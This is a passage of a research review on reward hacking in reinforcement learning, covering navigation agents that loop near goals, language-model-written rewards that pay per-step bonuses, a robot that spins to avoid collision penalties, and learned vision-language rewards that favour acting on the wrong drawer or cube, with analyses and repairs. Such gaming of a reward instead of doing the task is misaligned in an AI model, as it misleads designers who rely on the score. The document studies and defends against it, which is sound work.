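This is plausible because an agent has to reach the goal area regularly before it can learn that walking in and out of it earns more reward, and the original ZER agent succeeded in fewer than 30% of test episodes. The fix also raised SPL by a third for the large agent and by a fifth for the smaller one, as one would expect if the large agent had been exploiting the reward more.

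The best evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis is in *FGPrompt*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023). They trained agents in the same buildings with the same ZER reward, also for 500 million steps. The main novelty was how the agent compared the photo with what it saw. In the simplest version, the program stacked the two images and fed them into a single network, which could then match fine details directly.

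Their small agent, with about a fiftieth of the parameters of the large OVRL-v2 agent, reached a success rate of 90.4% and an SPL of 66.5. A version with a larger ResNet reached 92.3% and 68.5. An agent that looped until time ran out would have failed every episode. The small agent's route efficiency, 0.74, is also about the same as the large OVRL-v2 agent's after the repair, so it probably wasn't doing many laps before it stopped.

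Good task performance and long training are therefore not enough to produce the exploit. Both of these agents were smaller than the OVRL-v2 one, so size could still matter. The exploit may also depend on what the agent learns first. After facing the goal, an agent has to take eight steps that earn nothing overall (one out, six turns, one back in) before the next turn earns anything. An agent that learns early to stop as soon as its view matches the photo will rarely try this, while one that is slower to recognise the match will spend longer wandering around the goal area and have more chances to discover the loop. This is a guess, and luck could also explain the difference.

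There are also signs of trouble at smaller scales. The robot in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* had only a three-layer vision network and trained for 100 million steps, and the less efficient routes in the original ZER experiments also came from a small network. Scale may well make the full loop easier to find, but the loop earns more reward for an agent of any size.

### Later uses of both rewards

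The original ZER reward is still common. *REGNav* (2025) and *RSRNav* (2025) use it, as do Li and colleagues, whose agent reached an SPL of 71.2 on Gibson.

Li and colleagues complain that the reward leaves the agent prone to short-range oscillation and backtracking, for example when it is unsure which corridor to take. They attribute this to the lack of an explicit penalty for redundant movement, so they add a wandering penalty. The penalty is 1 point for each metre the agent walks plus 0.02 for each step it spends in a 25-centimetre cell it has already visited, with the sum multiplied by an adjustable weight.

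This would reduce the agent's gain from looping but not eliminate it. One lap covers half a metre and spends all 14 steps in cells the agent has visited before, so the penalty is 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78 times the weight. With a weight of 1, the agent would still gain about 2.2 points per lap. The weight would have to be above 3.8 to cancel the gain, and a penalty that large would also discourage exploration. Li and colleagues already worry that the penalty could teach an untrained agent to stay put, so they switch it on only after the agent has learned to make steady progress with the ZER reward. Shorter training may also help prevent looping, since their navigation policy trains for 20 million steps and the OVRL-v2 agent began to loop only after 300 million.

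*Omni-IGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the repaired form. It trains a drone with four cameras to find the place in a photo. It explicitly defines the angle as the one between the drone's front view and the goal view, sets it to π beyond one metre, and rewards the plain difference, so the loop earns nothing from the angle term. As printed, however, the success bonus of 2.5 to 5 points depends only on position and angle and does not require the drone to stop, so it is safe only if the episode ends as soon as the drone earns it.

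Other designers have left out the reward for turning. *SIGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier drone project from the same laboratory, used a reward formula with a distance term, a penalty for each step, and a bonus for being within a metre of the goal and within 25 degrees of its view. According to the paper, the reward follows ZER, but the formula has no term for reducing the angle. The agent still reached 86.3% success on Gibson. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* deliberately dropped the turning reward and found that the robot could learn the right orientation from a success reward that required it. The robot completed 55.0% of household tasks in new layouts, up from 36.2%, but the new reward also accepted a whole region of good positions as the goal and penalised collisions, so the improvement had several possible causes.

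*VLD* (2025) turns the facing reward into a small penalty on each step, which shrinks to zero as the agent's view overlaps more with the goal view. This term is never positive, so an agent can't gain reward from it by going round in circles. The agent gets the success bonus whichever way it finally faces, as long as it is close to the goal and could see enough of the goal view from its position if it turned the right way.

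## Bonuses paid on every step

An agent earns the ZER reward for turning the right way. A simpler design gives the agent a bonus on every step that it faces the right way. This is easier to program, but it can give far more reward than the designer intended. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents that work from images, compares the two designs. If an agent meets a condition at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode and keeps meeting it until the end, it earns a reward for the change once, but a reward for the state $T - t + 1$ times. For example, an agent that meets the condition at step 10 of 80 earns the reward for the state 71 times.

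In an endless episode, an agent does better to stay put if the bonus per step exceeds (1 − γ) times the task reward. With a task reward of 10 and γ at 0.99, the break-even bonus is 0.1 per step.

Penalties can have a similar effect. If an agent risks a penalty only when it moves, and it hasn't yet learned how to succeed, its best option is to stay where it is.

### A facing bonus written by a language model

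*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, a system in which a language model writes one short program that determines what an agent observes and another that computes its reward. LIMEN then trains an agent with these programs, measures how often it succeeds, and prompts the model for an improved version. One search tries 30 candidates.

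In the easiest of their five tasks, the agent has 80 steps to pick up a blue pyramid in a 9-by-9 grid that also contains other objects. As Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues explain in *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), an agent in this grid world can move forward, turn left or right, pick up, put down or toggle an object, and it can hold only one object at a time. The best reward program that LIMEN found for the task has five terms:

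| Term | Size | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-up | 10 | when it picks up the pyramid |
| Approach | 0.5 per cell | when it gets closer, with an equal loss for moving away |
| Adjacency | 0.5 | when it arrives next to the pyramid |
| Facing | 1.0 | on every step with the pyramid directly in front of it |
| Step penalty | −0.005 | on every step |

The paper's table of the reward gives the adjacency and facing bonuses the same form, as if both depended only on the agent's current position. In the printed program, however, the agent earns the adjacency bonus only if it is next to the pyramid now and was not one step earlier. The facing bonus depends only on what is in the cell in front of the agent, so the agent earns it again on every step it stays in that position.

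Suppose the agent takes ten steps to get in front of the pyramid, which leaves 70 steps, and picking up the pyramid ends the episode. The grid world has no wait action, but trying to put something down with empty hands should have the same effect. The table shows what the agent can still earn.

| Plan | Without discounting | With γ at 0.99 | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the pyramid now | 10 | 10 | Yes |
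| Face it until time runs out | 70 | 50 | No |
| Face it for 69 steps, then pick it up | 79 | 55 | Yes |

Facing the pyramid until time runs out earns five times as much as picking it up, even with discounting. The bonus per step, after the step penalty, is about ten times the break-even value. With fewer than 11 steps left, picking up the pyramid at once is better than never picking it up, but waiting to pick it up on the last step is better still. With γ at 0.99, an immediate pick-up would be the best plan only if it earned about 100 points instead of 10.

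Jaswal and colleagues state that the shaping terms guide the agent "while preserving the correct optimal policy". This is wrong for the program they printed if the correct policy is to pick up the pyramid promptly. Both the program and the statement remain in the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*.

The conclusion would hold even if picking up the pyramid didn't end the episode. The agent could then put the pyramid down and pick it up again, earning about 11 points every two steps.

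The adjacency bonus is much safer, but the agent can earn it more than once by walking around the pyramid. It stops being adjacent when it passes through a corner cell, then becomes adjacent again at the next side. This takes two steps forward and a turn, and earns 0.5 points minus 0.015 in step penalties. That is about 0.16 per step, which is still slightly above the break-even value.

LIMEN's rewards for two harder tasks, in which the agent must put one object next to another, have similar weaknesses. Both reward programs appear to give the agent 0.5 points on every step on which it holds the object and faces a suitable place to put it, which is above the break-even values of about 0.13 and 0.2. In the easier task, the agent also earns 2 points for picking up the object and loses 1.5 for putting it in the wrong place, so it gains 0.5 points each time it does both. In the harder task, the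 reward and the penalty are both 5 points, so the agent gains nothing by doing this.

A bonus on every step makes sense when the task is to stay in a good state. Another LIMEN reward gives a four-legged robot up to 4 points per step for being upright. The robot has to stay on its feet for 500 steps while the simulator pushes it, so the longer it collects this bonus, the better it is doing the task.

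### Why the agent can succeed anyway

Jaswal and colleagues retrained agents ten times with the final design for the pyramid task, and the agents succeeded in 99% of episodes on average. The agents clearly did not learn to let time run out while facing the pyramid.

The agents could still have learned to wait and pick up the pyramid at the end, since that counts as a success. Unlike the OVRL-v2 agent, they can track time, because their observations include how much of the episode has passed. A delay could show up in their return but not in their success rate. In the example above, an agent that started six cells away would earn about 14 points by picking up the pyramid promptly and about 83 by waiting until the last step. Checking for this would take almost no extra work, because LIMEN already records each candidate's return and includes it in its request to the language model.

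More likely, training ended before the agent learned to wait. The program ran 8,192 copies of the grid world in parallel and updated the policy after every 16 steps in each, so the 2 million steps of training allowed only about 15 rounds of updates. The OVRL-v2 agent trained for about 300 million steps before it began to exploit its reward.

The order in which the agent learns also helps. Consider an untrained agent that faces the pyramid and chooses evenly among its six actions. Three actions probably leave it facing the pyramid, two turn it away, and one picks the pyramid up. Ignoring discounting, the step penalty and the chance that it turns away and later returns, its value $V$ in this position satisfies

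$$V = \tfrac{1}{6}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + V),$$

which gives about 4.3. Waiting for one step is therefore worth about 5.3, compared with 10 for picking up the pyramid. The agent would soon waste its position by turning away, so early training strongly favours picking up the pyramid at once.

Once the agent picks up the pyramid reliably, waiting becomes the better choice. If the agent waits one step, it earns 1 point and then a discounted 9.9 points for the pickup, which is 0.9 points more than it would get by picking up the pyramid immediately. A longer run could therefore teach the agent to wait longer and longer without its reward ever falling along the way.

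LIMEN also chooses reward programs by the success rate of the agents they produce. If agents learn to wait forever within the training budget, their success rate is low and the search discards the reward. A reward whose best policy is equally bad survives if agents don't find that policy in time. The selected reward therefore suits that agent, algorithm and length of training, but there is little assurance that it will work in a longer run. The final agents trained for twice as long as those in the search, which is some evidence that the reward tolerates extra training, but only up to 2 million steps.

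For this task, the agent may not have needed the bonuses. When Jaswal and colleagues let the language model redesign only the observations and kept the original reward for success, agents succeeded 100% of the time. Shaping mattered far more for a robot arm that had to follow a moving target, where redesigning only the observations left success at 0%.

### Reward flooding

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found agents that did exploit a bonus of this kind. They asked language models to write rewards for MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles, and examined the rewards that failed. One of the two common faults was "reward flooding", in which rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The other was that the language models misunderstood the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

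A clear example comes from DoorKey-8×8, a puzzle in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

Even this small bonus makes circling worth more than reaching the goal if the episode is long enough. When reaching the goal earns 1 point and γ is 0.99, the break-even value is 0.01 points per step. Walking around a three-by-three block takes eight moves forward and four turns, so it earns 0.16 points in 12 steps, or about 0.013 per step.

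Wang and colleagues' procedure for repairing rewards includes a warning for such cases. The language model writes a reward function, and an agent trains with it for 500 episodes. The program issues a warning if the agent's mean reward, including shaping, is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%. Another warning covers shaping that is too weak. The model is then given its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final reward.

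The table shows average success rates over ten runs on five of the nine grid-world tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards in the third and fourth columns.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After revision | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
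| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Shaping helped a lot in DoorKey-8×8, where agents without it almost never succeeded. In LavaGap, where agents already succeeded in most episodes, the model's first attempt made them much worse. The drop is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but Wang and colleagues don't trace it to a particular fault.

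The first attempts also varied widely. In a separate experiment on DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues trained agents with all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%).

In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first version of the reward gave the agent 0.01 points for each step on which it held the key and a single bonus of 0.25 for opening the door. Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. Agents trained briefly with this version succeeded 29% of the time. The final version dropped the per-step bonus, and an agent trained with it for longer succeeded 99% of the time. The model also changed several other terms, so the improvement can't be credited to that correction alone.

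Much of the improvement came from telling the model which mistakes to avoid. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the feedback. When the model saw only the numerical results, success after revision fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring a general list of common mistakes, but not the warnings about the particular reward, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%.

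They then gave the model the list and a full description of the environment before its first attempt. One item on the list was to avoid rewards that accumulate and to prefer bonuses that the agent can earn only once. In this fairer comparison, revision made less difference:

| Model | Task | Informed first attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
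| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest case for revision was Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where four of the ten runs improved and the other six stayed the same. If revision had no effect, four changed runs would all move in the same direction one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence even before the correction. With only ten runs each and large variation, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

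Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler search with the same number of model calls and training episodes. The model wrote two rewards, revised the better one twice using only the numerical results, and kept the best. Average success was 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the procedure with warnings. These differences were not significant either.

The warning rule makes mistakes in both directions. In a small test with three runs per task, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the rule had led the model to change rewards that were working. The rule did worse on simulated running robots. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a mean reward of about 2,000 and issued a warning after every trial. The model responded by removing useful parts of the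 reward.

The rule would also not flag an agent that delays finishing the task. LIMEN's agent would trigger the warning if it faced the pyramid until time ran out, because it would have high reward and zero success. But if it picked up the pyramid on the last step, its success rate would be high and there would be no warning.

The LIMEN prompt included an instruction to the language model to avoid reward hacking and misleading proxies. Wang and colleagues' instruction to avoid accumulating rewards is more specific and describes the fault in LIMEN's facing bonus. Nobody has tested whether their instruction would have prevented that fault.

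### An agent that spun to avoid collisions

In *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments*, Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020) encountered the opposite problem, a penalty that discouraged the agent from moving. They trained agents to find named objects without hitting anything, so that the same policy could control a real robot. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its target and about 0.002 for each step forward. It lost 0.25 for a collision, which also ended the episode.

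In an early version, the agent learned to spin in place. Turning on the spot earns nothing, but it can't cause a collision. For an agent that doesn't yet know how to find its target, this is a sensible choice. Suppose every attempt ends either at the target or in a collision, and $s$ is the chance of success. Ignoring discounting and the small reward for moving, trying is better than spinning only if

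$$s - 0.25(1 - s) > 0,$$

that is, if the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. The reward for moving hardly helps, because it takes 125 steps forward to make up for one collision.

An agent that reliably finds its target earns about 1 point under this reward, which is more than it earns by spinning. The spinning agent was stuck at a local maximum, where every small change in its behaviour lowered its reward. Under LIMEN's facing bonus, by contrast, the policy that earns the most reward is itself bad, but the agent may not find it.

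Morad and colleagues solved the problem by giving the agent 0.25 points whenever it reached a position far enough from all those it had already visited. This offsets the penalty for one collision, so moving can be worthwhile before the agent has found its target. They report the spinning in a single sentence and give no figures for it.

The new reward could have created a different problem, because four new positions were worth as much as the target. But reaching the target ended the episode automatically, so an agent could keep exploring only by staying away from it.

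### Exploring instead of stopping

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, used an exploration reward in a task where the agent must choose to stop. The agent had 500 steps to find an object of a given type, such as a chair. It earned 2.5 points for stopping correctly and lost 0.0001 per step. The program also divided the building into cubes 2.5 metres wide, and on every step the agent earned

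$$0.25 \times \frac{0.995^{t}}{v},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far in the episode and $v$ is the number of steps the agent has spent in its current cube. The reward therefore shrinks if the agent lingers, and also as the episode goes on.

The bonus can still be large enough that the agent earns more by delaying its stop. If a step forward is 25 centimetres, walking straight through a new cube takes ten steps and earns about 0.7 points near the start of an episode. Suppose the agent sees its target at step 50 and γ is 0.99. A 20-step detour through two new cubes earns about 1 point and reduces the value of stopping by only about 0.46.

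Ye and colleagues observed behaviour that fits this calculation. Their agents often wandered near the target before stopping, and some approached it and then walked past. These failures generally occurred when the agent saw its target early in the episode, which is when exploration earns the most.

The agents also rarely turned around to survey a room, as a person might. Ye and colleagues blame the exploration reward for this too, because it encourages the agent to visit places rather than look at them. If an agent has already spent ten steps in a cube, making a full circle there in twelve 30-degree turns would earn about 0.19 points, while spending those twelve steps walking through new cubes would earn about 1.1, ignoring the reward's decline over the episode.

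The explanation is plausible, but Ye and colleagues did not test it by training an agent with a reward for seeing new areas. The agents' memory networks may also have contributed. Agents that could tilt their cameras spent most of their time looking at the floor, which Ye and colleagues attribute to these networks working better with simpler images. If so, an agent might avoid looking around a cluttered room regardless of its exploration reward.

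As a partial remedy, they trained a second policy that shared most of the first one's network but received only the reward for success. The first policy controlled the agent for most of training, and the second took over for the last fifth. On the validation buildings, SPL rose from 7.6 to 9.8, but the success rate fell from 30.8% to 26.6%. Switching the original policy to the success reward worked less well than training a second policy, with an SPL of 8.4 and a success rate of 23.1%. The second policy took more direct routes when it succeeded, but it explored less, and its most common failure was giving up the search too early.

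## Learned visual rewards and acting on the wrong object

Hand-written rewards depend on facts that a program can look up, such as which drawer moved or how far away the mug is. A simulator records these facts, but a robot in a real kitchen has only its cameras. Designers therefore increasingly use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to score how well the robot followed its instruction. One model can score many tasks, so designers don't have to write a new reward for each. But a robot can sometimes earn a high score by doing the right thing to the wrong object. Training can then make this mistake more common even as the robot gets better at its task, so the problem is easy to miss.

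### From images and words to a number

Some methods use an existing model as it is. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe two of them. In the first, one network turns the camera image into a list of numbers $u$, another turns the instruction into a list $v$, and the reward is their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The second method asks a model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

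Other methods train the model on robot videos first. For *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one model. The first judges which of two frames is closer to the goal, the second estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is complete. Nobody had to label the videos, because they assumed that a frame 30% of the way through a successful video shows 30% progress.

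These labels are rough, since a robot can spend half a video reaching for something. On new videos, the trained model matched the label exactly only 13.87% of the time, compared with 13.10% before training and about 9% for random guessing. It came within 0.2 of the label about half the time. The progress score was still the most useful of the three for improving policies in simulation, so a reward can help even when it is quite inaccurate.

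Running such a large model on every step is slow, so Wu and colleagues query it once every few steps and repeat the last score in between. The agent therefore receives the progress score as a reward on every step, and waiting can yield more reward than finishing if success ends the episode. With γ at 0.99 and the score unscaled, staying at 90% progress forever gives a discounted return of 90.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

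Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that similarity scores produce many false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that did not follow the instruction. The scores stayed high when the researchers changed the video or instruction so that the two no longer matched, for example by playing the video backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction or cutting off the second half of a two-part task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

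They then trained agents in three game worlds. On average, agents with a visual reward scored 41% to 49% below agents that received only a bonus for seeing new things, while agents with no extra reward scored 28% below that same group. Adding a visual reward to the novelty bonus lowered scores by 27% to 38%.

Huang and colleagues also started from a correct reward, and found that removing some of the true rewards did less harm than adding small false rewards of 0.1 in parts of the map. The comparison isn't quite even, because a given percentage of the map contains far more places than the same percentage of the few true goals. There is still good reason to expect the same result elsewhere, because a missing reward leaves the agent to keep searching, whereas a false one teaches it to do something else.

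The proposed remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. It also subtracts the share of steps on which that instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7. In MiniGrid, BiMI raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5. But the novelty bonus alone is a better baseline. Adding BiMI to that bonus raised the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 0.174 to 0.267, made little difference in MiniGrid (55.5 to 57.7), and lowered the score in the survival game Crafter from 19.7 to 11.0.

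### RoboReward and Robometer

The newer reward models learn from examples of failure as well as success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to watch a whole episode and score it from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot videos show successes, so the team created examples of failure by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. The training set had 45,072 scored episodes.

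On 2,831 test episodes that people had checked, the larger model was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models and slightly below GPT-5 mini's 0.691. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policies trained with it.

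Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, gives more detailed feedback. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame, and to judge which of two videos shows the better attempt. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that nobody had scored. Its training set contains more than a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot. Some examples pair a video with the instruction for a different task, so the correct progress is zero.

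On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for training with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's false positives. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer seemed to have largely solved this problem.

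### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested whether it had. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. They measured these outcomes from the simulator's records, which the reward model did not receive.

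The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further with PPO, which limits the size of each policy update, for 5,040 episodes per run. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames. It was given once at the end of each episode, so the robot couldn't collect it repeatedly, unlike the agent that turned in and out of the goal circle.

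For comparison, other runs used true task completion as the reward, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the percentage-point change in each outcome over 512 test episodes.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
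| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Every run with the Robometer reward led to more wrong-object failures than any run with the completion reward, and this was still true after three more runs with each. The runs differed only in the reward, so the reward caused the difference in failures.

The last row uses the method that Liang and colleagues recommend for training robots. On every step, it adds the estimated progress (at most 1) and subtracts 1 point. Once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, it skips the subtraction and ends the episode. Only that last step can earn a positive reward, so the robot can't accumulate reward by waiting. But it benefits from ending the episode early, which it can do by opening the wrong drawer. In another set of drawer episodes, the test for success was positive for 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. The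 positive result also came about 59 steps earlier for the wrong-object failures.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulation, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after Robometer training and to 10.0% after completion training. The 14.2-point difference between the two has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with completion.

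### Why the usual checks passed

Success rose during training, which is one thing a designer would normally check. The other common check is how well the reward model distinguishes successes from failures, and its standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

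On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because most failures were of a much easier kind, in which the robot opened no drawer far enough to count. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. The overall AUROC is the weighted average of the two:

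$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Lee and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and training results, but average accuracy can be informative across many reward models and still miss a rare failure that becomes common during training.

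### Why training increases both outcomes

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of reward training. Suppose training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It then maximizes

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $x$ is a complete episode, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi(x)$ are its probabilities before and after training. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed. A large β makes change expensive.

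At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ must be zero. With a constant μ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, this gives

$$r(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \beta - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each episode by the exponential of its reward. When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and an outcome $c$ that started with a share $p_0(c)$ of the episodes ends with about

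$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all episodes. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if it is below that of success.

On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all episodes together 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. The next table applies the formula to these numbers, assuming that all episodes of the same kind have the same score. The last two columns swap the scores of successes and wrong-object failures.

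| Strength of training | Success | Wrong object | Other failure | Success, scores swapped | Wrong object, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Weak (β = 0.5) | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% | 28.1% | 24.4% |
| Strong (β = 0.05) | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| Very strong (β = 0.01) | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

With weak training, which of the two scores higher makes little difference, because both become more common as the other failures become less common. The measured rates after Robometer training, 27.4% and 25.0%, are close to those in this row. The ranking determines the outcome only with strong training.

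Individual episodes show the same pattern. In a second drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues compared outcomes in the same test scenes before and after training. Across five runs, 302 failures that had not involved the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

They also produced the strong case, in which they left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a small program to choose which of 24 noise sequences the policy should start from. In one such run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4, so here the problem would at least have shown in the success rate.

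The formula is only approximate for PPO, which limits each update but did not penalize the total distance from the starting policy in these experiments. The formula also covers only behaviour that the starting policy already shows, so it could not have been used to predict the turning loop that the image-goal agent discovered after 300 million steps.

### Predicting the mistake before training

The rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions in advance. Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy.

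This case needed a different comparison because correct and wrong stacks competed directly. The policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whichever cube was there, so learning to prefer one position would replace correct stacks with wrong ones, or the reverse. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, so wrong stacks were predicted to increase if the decoy was there and was nearly the same red as the correct cube.

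| Placement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the third case, Robometer scored the red cube clearly higher than the blue one. The policy's choice depended on position in much the same way with both decoys, so the blue examples shifted it towards the target's position. In the first placement, training on true success instead of Robometer's score eliminated the wrong stacks.

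To choose the right comparison, the designer first has to find out which outcomes the policy can substitute for one another. In the second placement, the few decoy stacks scored about 0.52 on average, above the overall average of 0.34. Applying the rule as on the drawer task would have predicted an increase that did not happen.

The check was correct in all nine main experiments, seven of them predicted in advance. It takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Someone has to label the wrong-object failures, but on a real robot a person can do that by watching the videos. In the videos of the Franka arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its trials, so the check would have flagged the problem.

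### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each episode, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-renders the images. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show both the upper and middle drawers closed.

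This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training with the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. On the stacking task, it removed the wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, policies trained with it opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate.

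Two control experiments support the explanation. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help. Withholding the reward whenever another object had moved by more than a millimetre reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

**The repair needs a simulator that can restore and redraw each scene, and a list of the objects the instruction names.** It doesn't need labeled outcomes. A robot can benefit if it trains in simulation first, as the Franka policies did, but not if it learns entirely in the real world.

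The method would also need changes for some tasks. If the robot has to move a box to reach a mug and the instruction mentions only the mug, putting the box back could produce an impossible image. The repair also can't correct mistakes with the right object, such as putting the named cup down in the wrong place. Because the repair hides what happened to everything else, the robot isn't penalized for knocking over a vase, and a designer who cares about such damage would need to add a separate penalty.

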